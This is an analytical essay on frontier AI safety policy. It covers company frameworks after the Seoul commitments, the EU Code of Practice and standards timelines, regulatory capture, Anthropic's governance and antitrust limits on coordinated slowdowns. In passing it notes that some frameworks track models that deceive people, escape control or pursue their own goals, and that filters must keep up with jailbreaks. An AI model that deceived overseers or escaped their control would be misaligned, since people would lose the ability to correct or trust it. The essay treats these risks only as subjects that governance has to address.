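Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

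METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies when they signed. Four more companies joined later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks by December 2025, with more than half of those frameworks announced that year.

Some of the dates strongly suggest that companies were responding to the deadline. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit, and said it was keeping its Seoul promise. Google DeepMind published a revised version of its own framework the next day. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, predicted that several more companies would publish that week to appear to comply.

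Anthropic's example may therefore have brought in OpenAI and perhaps Google DeepMind, but an agreed date did more to bring in Meta and most of the later companies. The agreement also drew heavily on the leaders' frameworks. Its signatories promised to set thresholds, explain their protections and stop if the protections fell short, which was close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already written.

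The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had still missed at least one part of the commitment. Meta was one of them, although it had published on time. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) divides the group's results into six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

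METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise. The eight companies faced no penalty beyond a bad grade from a watchdog.

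### How long agreements take

The Frontier Model Forum launched on 26 July 2023 and announced its agreement to share warnings 20 months later, on 28 March 2025. The Forum's *Publications* lists a short paper from October 2023 on testing models by attacking them, and a paper from November 2024 on the components of safety frameworks, which came 14 months after Anthropic had published a complete framework. The Forum had four members at first and six from May 2024, so the number of members can't explain the delay. Companies may find it much harder to agree on sharing secrets than on describing good practice.

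The European Union wrote its Code of Practice for advanced AI models in a little over nine months. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The Commission published drafts in November, December and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice including transparency obligations*. It had hoped to finish in May 2025 but finished on 10 July.

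A fixed deadline and independent drafters probably helped. The duties that the Code explained were due to begin on 2 August 2025, a date the drafters could not easily miss. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that 13 independent experts wrote the text after hearing from more than 1,000 interested parties. Companies could object to a rule, but none could veto it. Models already on the market had two more years to comply, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

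Formal standards have taken much longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the AI Act. The original deadline was April 2025, later moved to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). These included giving the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, and the bodies aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission must then check each standard before companies can rely on it to show that they comply with the law.

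In a newsletter, Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, requirements that no existing standard covered, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most varied committees in European standard-setting. These standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Their delay is evidence of how slowly the formal process works, but a standard for frontier models might be quicker or slower.

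The delay has also held back the law. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU mostly gave itself more time. When a legislature relies on consensus standards to fill in the details of its laws, late standards can delay those laws.

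| Practice or agreement | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | September 2023 | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta's framework | September 2023 | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI's final framework | September 2023 | August 2025 | 23 |
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | July 2023 | March 2025 | 20 |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | 9 |
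| European standards for high-risk AI | May 2023 | Late 2026 (target) | At least 41 |

The table counts the time to the four company frameworks from the month Anthropic published its first framework. It counts the time to the agreements from when work on them began, which makes the EU Code look faster. The Code took 22 months if counted from that same month.

If we assume one major model every four months, OpenAI's framework arrived before the next model, Meta's arrived about four models later, and the European standards will have taken at least ten models to arrive. Setting an example was therefore the fastest way to bring in a willing company, but it brought in reluctant ones no faster than an agreement did.

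Voluntary adoption was not much faster than law either. California's SB 53 became law 24 months after Anthropic's first framework, and only a month after xAI finished its own. xAI had taken almost two years to follow its rivals' example, but it revised its framework again within about three months of the law's passage. In the new version, released at the end of 2025, just before the law took effect, xAI said that it complied with the statute.

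### What the frameworks share

Publication dates don't show whether a framework is strong or weak. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks by which of nine elements each contains.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Protections for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of how the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
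| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 include all nine elements, while Cohere's includes four. The elements every company accepts tend to be easy to promise, and a process for updating a policy takes almost no effort. Security for model weights is expensive, but a company has its own reasons to protect its most valuable property from theft. Fewer companies promise to halt development or to test their models in the way most likely to reveal a danger.

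METR also counts Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as all having conditions for stopping, though their policies differ greatly. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. OpenAI lets its chief executive, or someone he appoints, accept the remaining risk and release the model. Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

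The companies don't even cover the same dangers. Meta covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated AI research or loss of control over a model. Cohere concentrates on problems such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Google DeepMind covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated research, manipulation and models that pursue their own goals.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The marks were low, and many of the commitments were vague. Frameworks had spread to twelve companies in a little over two years, but much less of Anthropic's original strictness had spread with them.

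### Whether agreement means the lowest standard

How strict an industry agreement can be depends on how the group makes decisions. Critics of such agreements say that a group can go no further than its least willing member, which is true if each member has a veto. Suppose five developers would accept compulsory tests of up to 60, 45, 30, 20 and 5 days. If each has a veto, they will agree on 5 days. If a majority can bind the rest, they can agree on 30, because three of the five would accept at least that much. If the most reluctant developer leaves and the other four need unanimity, they can agree on 20 days, but the agreement won't cover the developer that left.

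Formal standards bodies usually require more than a majority vote but less than unanimity. They define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues by any important group, so one company should not be able to block a standard, though a few large ones acting together might.

The Seoul commitments are a useful test of the critics' argument, because each company could refuse to sign. The text was stronger than the critics would expect. The signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Google DeepMind had made no such commitment in the framework it published four days earlier.

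The signatories could accept strict wording because each company chose its own thresholds. They also said their approaches might change as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. A company that disliked the wording could set a very high threshold, rewrite its policy later or, like Mistral, publish nothing. The reluctant members therefore weakened the obligation to follow the agreement more than its wording.

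The EU Code could keep a strict rule without every company's agreement. Meta refused to sign, but it couldn't remove the Code's limit on unacceptable risks for everyone else. This is good evidence that vetoes lower a standard more than broad consultation does. The drafters also lost less by proceeding without Meta because the AI Act still applied to it.

Standards can also fall without any agreement. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is an advocacy group, but Anthropic's February rewrite and the other companies' clauses about their rivals support its general point.

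All four companies had signed the Seoul promise to stop if necessary, yet they lowered their standards without any shared body telling them to. Critics expect the same result from a committee. Having one developer go first avoids this only while that developer can withstand the disadvantages of being stricter.

OpenAI loosened parts of its safety policy in April 2025 but tightened another. In February, it still listed persuasion among the dangers it assessed, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main categories in the April version were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, a danger now had to meet five conditions to count, including being plausible, measurable and severe. OpenAI tightened the policy by promising reports on how well its safeguards work.

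Google DeepMind moved in the other direction. The February 2025 version of its safety framework addressed models that might deceive people and escape their control (Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025)), and by September it had added harmful manipulation. Within a few months, one company had stopped tracking persuasion as a main danger and another had started tracking something very similar. If frameworks were converging on a standard, high or low, the two companies should have been moving the same way.

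### Volvo's seat belt

Supporters of leading by example often mention Volvo. In 1959 the Swedish company began fitting its cars with a three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed to hold both the chest and the hips. Earlier belts usually crossed only the lap. Volvo held a patent on the design but gave up an advantage over its competitors by letting them use it without charge. The belt eventually became standard around the world.

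Seat belts took a long time to spread. The US government required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced its design, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them, and most other states followed. In Britain, about 40 percent of drivers and front-seat passengers wore belts before the law required it in 1983, and more than 90 percent did soon afterwards.

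Volvo produced a good seat belt design and showed that ordinary cars could have it. It also collected evidence, including a study of about 28,000 accidents in Sweden that it presented in 1967. Governments could then require something that carmakers knew how to build and researchers knew would save lives. But carmakers installed the belts everywhere, and people wore them, largely because of the law. This fits Holden Karnofsky's best argument for going first, that legislators find it easier to require what a company already does.

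Anthropic has a harder task than Volvo did, because a filter against biological weapons mostly protects strangers, while a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. Even with that benefit, most drivers did not wear one. Researchers could also count deaths with and without seat belts, but nobody has comparable figures for AI filters.

The larger difference is how long a good design lasts. Britain didn't make drivers wear seat belts until 24 years after Bohlin invented his, and people died because of the delay, but his design still worked. An AI filter, however, has to keep up with new jailbreaks. A law that required every developer to install the filters of May 2025 would soon protect very little, so legislators would have to specify what a filter must stop and keep testing whether it does.

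## Capture: whether a few firms end up writing the rules

Whoever specifies what an AI filter must stop also decides which companies' filters pass. Most people who understand these filters well work for companies that sell AI, so legislators and standards bodies have to take advice from firms with money at stake. A firm can capture a rule this way without bribery or bad faith, because it may sincerely believe in a rule that also helps it.

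In a well-known example from the economist Bruce Yandle in 1983, Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers gained from the same laws because they could sell alcohol while the stores were shut. In AI safety, one company can play both roles, supporting a rule on principle and also profiting from it. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives, but they can look at what the rule does to the company's competitors and to the public.

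### How a safety rule can help its authors

A safety rule can help a large company by burdening its smaller rivals more. Suppose tests, audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of sales for a company that sells $20 billion of AI a year, and 10 percent for one that sells $200 million. The large company may gain more from its rival's difficulties than it spends on compliance.

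A rule can also suit the products of the firms that wrote it. A requirement to monitor users' conversations suits a developer that runs its models on its own computers, but a developer that publishes its weights can't comply because it never sees the conversations. But there is a real safety argument for treating open-weight models strictly, since nobody can recall them after release.

One way to judge such a rule is by whether it specifies a method or a result. A rule that forbids a model from significantly helping a novice make a biological weapon lets an open-weight developer look for its own solution. In 2025, for example, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data made it much harder for others to teach the model the subject later. A rule that required conversation filters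 would exclude this approach.

Companies may also adopt a mild rule to keep legislators from acting. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett studied toxic emissions in the United States and concluded in 2000 that firms cut pollution voluntarily when the threat of regulation grew. This can benefit the public, which gets some protection without waiting for a law. But a firm with this motive will adopt only the mildest rule that removes the threat.

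Among critics of capture, start-ups therefore fear that the rules will be too demanding for all but the largest companies to follow, while safety campaigners fear they will be too weak to make those companies change.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about why people should be both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

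Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said Anthropic would prefer one federal standard to different rules in each state.

Amodei was largely right about SB 53. Its main duties apply to almost no start-ups, and they mostly require large developers to publish and follow a plan. The law suited Anthropic, which had published such a plan two years earlier and so had less to change than a rival without one. But complying was a modest amount of work for any company with $500 million in sales.

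His point about customers is weaker. Most of the start-ups that pay Anthropic build products on Claude. A company could want many more customers like these and still be glad if fewer start-ups trained competing models.

Sacks was no more neutral than Amodei, though that doesn't make him wrong. He co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, and he worked for an administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

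The federal bill that Anthropic circulated a year later points to a different kind of capture. If critics are right that the bill was weak and could block stronger rules, Anthropic was trying to keep regulation light, nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged. A company might support a demanding rule that it already follows but resist one that would make it delay a model. Legislators therefore have to judge each of its proposals separately, even if it has a reputation for caution.

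### Who can hold Anthropic to its word

If other developers and lawmakers copy a company because it says it puts safety first, it matters who can make that company keep its promises. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes an unusual division of power.

| Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of the board |
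| The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Other employees, through a special class of shares | Certain limited matters only |
| Public shareholders | One vote per share |
| Strategic business partners, mainly | None, except where the law requires it |

The Trust's members are meant to be independent, have no financial interest in the company, and know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The shares that give the Trust, the founders and the employees these special powers carry no right to profits.

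All the other shareholders together have 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they can't outvote the founders. This protects Anthropic's safety policy from investors who might want to switch off an expensive filter, but it also prevents investors from forcing a stricter policy on the founders. Founder control is common in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg has it at Meta, which has no trust to choose most of its directors.

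The Trust is the strongest check in this structure. The board approves changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the Trust could replace most of a board that had severely weakened the policy. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than for AI safety. Fortune reported in October that the founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. In Mowshowitz's view, the Trust will run the company after that.

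If he is right about the employees, they have leverage, because the founders would need their support to defeat a Trust that was defending a safety promise. This fits Holden Karnofsky's view that the RSP works mostly because staff take it seriously. It also means that the promise is in danger if the founders and staff both come to believe that Anthropic has to break it to keep up with competitors.

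Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to do so. In a listed company as valuable as Anthropic, $2 million in shares would be enough. Someone harmed by a model could not sue on these grounds, and the investors who could will usually care more about profit.

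The filing gives a further reason for doubt. Mowshowitz reads it as Anthropic's attempt to look as much like a normal company as possible by playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Share filings tend to be cautious because lawyers write them with lawsuits in mind. Even so, a policymaker judging how much Anthropic will sacrifice should give some weight to what it tells investors.

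### Who is outside the planned Standards Authority

An agreement among several companies keeps any one of them from writing the rules alone, but the founding companies can still favour themselves as a group. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first evaluations by their planned Standards Authority.

That would spare Meta the cost of the tests, but it could become a disadvantage if Meta is also absent when the Authority writes them. The Authority might design its tests around models that run on a developer's own computers. By the time Meta's models were capable enough for the standards to cover them, customers and insurers might already expect the Authority's approval, and a legislature might have copied its rules.

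The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that the Authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Some people feared that it would create a new barrier to entry and make it hard for open-source developers to help set the standards.

Where the Authority draws the line determines which models have to pass its tests. Suppose the founders' best models score 92, 90 and 88 on its benchmark, an open-weight model scores 84, and a start-up's model scores 70. With the line at 86, only the founders have to pay for tests, but they are also the only ones who can advertise an approved model. With the line at 80, the open-weight developer has to pass as well. If the founders draw the line after seeing the scores, they can choose which competitors have to pass. They could avoid suspicion of doing this by announcing the line before anyone runs the benchmark,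 but models improve so fast that they would have to redraw it often.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is cruder, because a smaller model can also be dangerous. But it is harder for developers to skew in their favor, because legislators debated it in public and no developer can change it at a private meeting.

Governments are also outside the Authority, and none would oversee it. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. The first details of the Authority emerged two days later, just after Bill Gates had said that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

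### How steel makers packed a vote against plastic

The 1988 US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* shows how companies can capture a standards body that has open membership and an elaborate procedure. The dispute was over electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside buildings.

The National Fire Protection Association, a private organisation, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many American states and cities adopt the Code as law, and builders and inspectors often refuse products that it doesn't approve. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to add its product to the Code alongside steel conduit. Plastic conduit was easier to bend, cheaper to install and less likely to cause a short circuit. But there was scientific reason for concern that it could burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

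A panel of experts approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies, and they agreed to recruit new members to vote against plastic conduit. They signed up 230 people. Allied found 155 of these, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership fees and expenses.

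At the meeting, group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct their votes. Few of the recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion. The plastic proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had got around the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had genuinely believed, at least in part, that plastic conduit was unsafe. But it still held Allied liable for subverting the process and put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

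Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, since many governments adopted the Code. American law lets competitors lobby together, even for a law that would hurt a rival. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. It held that a company with a financial interest and a vote in a private association of market participants is not immune from liability for harm that the association's standard does in the market, apart from any adoption into law. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

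If the founders of an AI standards body were its only voting members, they could set its rules without directing other people's votes by walkie-talkie, as Allied did. Even if their safety concerns were sincere, as Allied's partly were, that would not make the process fair.

The ruling also means that antitrust law restrains companies that write standards together more than a single company that persuades lawmakers to copy its practices. Antitrust law generally protects Anthropic when it lobbies California to require safety frameworks, even if Sacks is right about its motives. If Anthropic voted in a private body to exclude a rival's model, the rival could sue. The main protection against self-serving lobbying is a legislature that also listens to the company's opponents.

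### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal without weighing any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which compares an agreement's benefits to competition with its harm.

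A joint delay looks a lot like a limit on output. In his 2025 paper, Felstead examines a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for what developers should do when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The developer would stop working on that model and similar ones and notify the other developers, who would also stop. They would resume only after someone had investigated the danger and the developers had met certain safety conditions.

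The legal risk depends heavily on how the developers cooperate. The table shows Felstead's view of four versions of a pause and two other kinds of cooperation.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | The developers have no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High | Competitors agree to limit output |
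| Each developer signs with the same auditor and pauses when any of them fails a test | Uncertain | One company's failure stops another's work, but independent, objective tests may help to justify it |
| A law requires the pause | None | The developers are obeying the law |
| Developers agree on a minimum price for safer models | High | This is price fixing, even if the money pays for safety research |
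| Developers share safety methods and incident reports | Depends on the content | Plans and prices are more sensitive than technical warnings |

Shared release conditions fall somewhere in the middle. If three companies sign a promise not to release any model until 30 days after its tests, a court could see an agreement to delay products. The companies are safer if an independent body publishes a 30-day standard and each company decides for itself whether to follow it. This helps explain why Anthropic makes its own promises about matching its competitors' protections. No competitor has agreed to them, so they probably don't count as an agreement.

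OpenAI's charter is a harder case. The company promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help. Felstead thinks that acceptance could turn a generous promise into an illegal limit on competition. He adds that the conditions are so vague that the promise may never take effect.

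Sharing information about attacks is much safer. The antitrust agencies cleared the sharing of cyber threat information in 2014, reasoning that it is usually very technical and unlike information about prices or business plans. Brookings argues that the same is true of information about AI safety. A developer can describe a new jailbreak to a rival without revealing when its next model will come out. Joint testing is less clearly safe, because sharing an unreleased model reveals a company's plans. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only public ones, possibly because they feared attention from regulators.

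American law gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. A 2004 act requires courts to judge their standard-setting by the rule of reason. To qualify, a body must follow formal standard-setting procedures, such as openness and a right of appeal. The protection doesn't extend to the companies in the body, so three firms can't shield a private pact just by calling it a standards authority.

### The argument over an antitrust exemption

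*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes ways to clarify antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow a pause in response to a specific danger, through a public, time-limited process that is open to review. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the one it passed for cybersecurity in 2015.

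The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without Congress. In December 2024, they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which described arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. Felstead wants them to issue new ones that cover AI safety research. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, through a procedure called a business review. This is more work for the companies, but it lets the government examine the actual agreement.

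Felstead saw a hopeful sign in Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, who had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But in September 2026, three days after Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He didn't name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion.

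Others in the administration shared his suspicion. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators were more sympathetic, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes their attempt to put one into law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

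The companies were soon sued. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a claim that the four illegally agreed to slow down AI, making customers' subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. They wanted binding safety rules to come from governments that answer to the public, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*. To win, they would need to prove that the companies had an agreement. Chief executives publicly praising the same idea does not necessarily show that, but a detailed shared timetable would be much stronger evidence.

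For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to unnamed antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned of a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law. The majority's opposition is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby and the exemption would cover some of the country's most valuable companies.

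One of the experts raised a more basic problem. American courts may not be allowed to accept safety as a justification for less competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition and the engineers could not overrule it. Brookings offers the society's ethics code as a model for AI safety standards, but that code included the ban on competitive bidding.

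Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on AI safety agreements by the time the Chamber published these answers. The companies may not need a broad exemption for most of what they plan. Rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors look like ordinary standard-setting, and a business review could settle many of the doubts. A coordinated slowdown, however, limits output by design, and the companies that would have to slow down would also benefit if nobody could overtake them. If the public needs a slowdown, it would be safer for a government to order one than for the companies to negotiate one in private.

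### Safeguards against capture

Open membership reduces the risk that founders will write rules for rivals who have no say in them. Meta, open-weight developers and smaller companies could object to a test before it took effect. But the steel makers used open membership to pack a meeting, so a standards body also has to limit the votes of any one group. ANSI's benchmark for bodies that write safety standards is that no single interest group holds more than a third of the seats. Under that limit, developers could hold at most three seats on a committee of nine, however many joined.

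Every developer, large or small, may prefer cheap tests and little publicity, so including a wider range of companies can't solve this problem. Seats for outsiders help because biosecurity experts, customers and representatives of the public have less reason to accept tests and disclosure rules that suit the developers, provided they don't depend on those developers for their next job or research grant. They also need enough seats to block a decision.

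Published reasons make it harder to hide favouritism in technical details. Another Supreme Court case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), began with a letter about the society's safety code for boilers. The vice-chairman of the committee in charge of part of the code was an executive at a company that made a boiler safety device. He helped draft a question about a competitor's device, and the committee's chairman, without a committee vote, sent a reply suggesting that the device was unsafe. The executive's company then used the reply to discourage the competitor's customers. If the society had been required to publish the question and the names of the people who wrote the answer, the conflict of interest would have been easier to spot.

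An appeal gives a company a remedy when a biased decision shuts out its product. Indian Head appealed to the association's own board, which looked only at whether anyone had broken the rules. An AI company needs an appeal to people who had no part in the original decision and can examine whether the result was fair. The appeal also needs to be fast, because a model would be outdated after seven years, the time plastic conduit waited for approval in tall buildings.

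Exemptions for small firms keep fixed costs from driving out competition. In the earlier example, an exemption would spare the developer with $200 million in sales from spending a tenth of that on compliance. But a small company can make a dangerous model, especially if it publishes the weights. A better rule would exempt small firms from paperwork but not from tests for catastrophic abilities, and would pay for those tests out of larger members' fees.

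These measures do little good if the members can ignore them or change them later. Government supervision addresses that problem and the danger that companies will agree on a rule just strict enough to discourage legislation. The SEC can reject FINRA's rules and hear appeals from its members, and a federal AI agency could do the same for an industry body.

Supervisors can be captured too, because they may rely on companies for information or hope to work for them later. The White House shared its framework for testing frontier models with only a select group of companies, so their competitors had no chance to challenge it. A supervisor should therefore publish its reasons and answer to the courts. Even with the risk of capture, a supervisor could overrule the three companies, which their September plan did not allow anyone to do.
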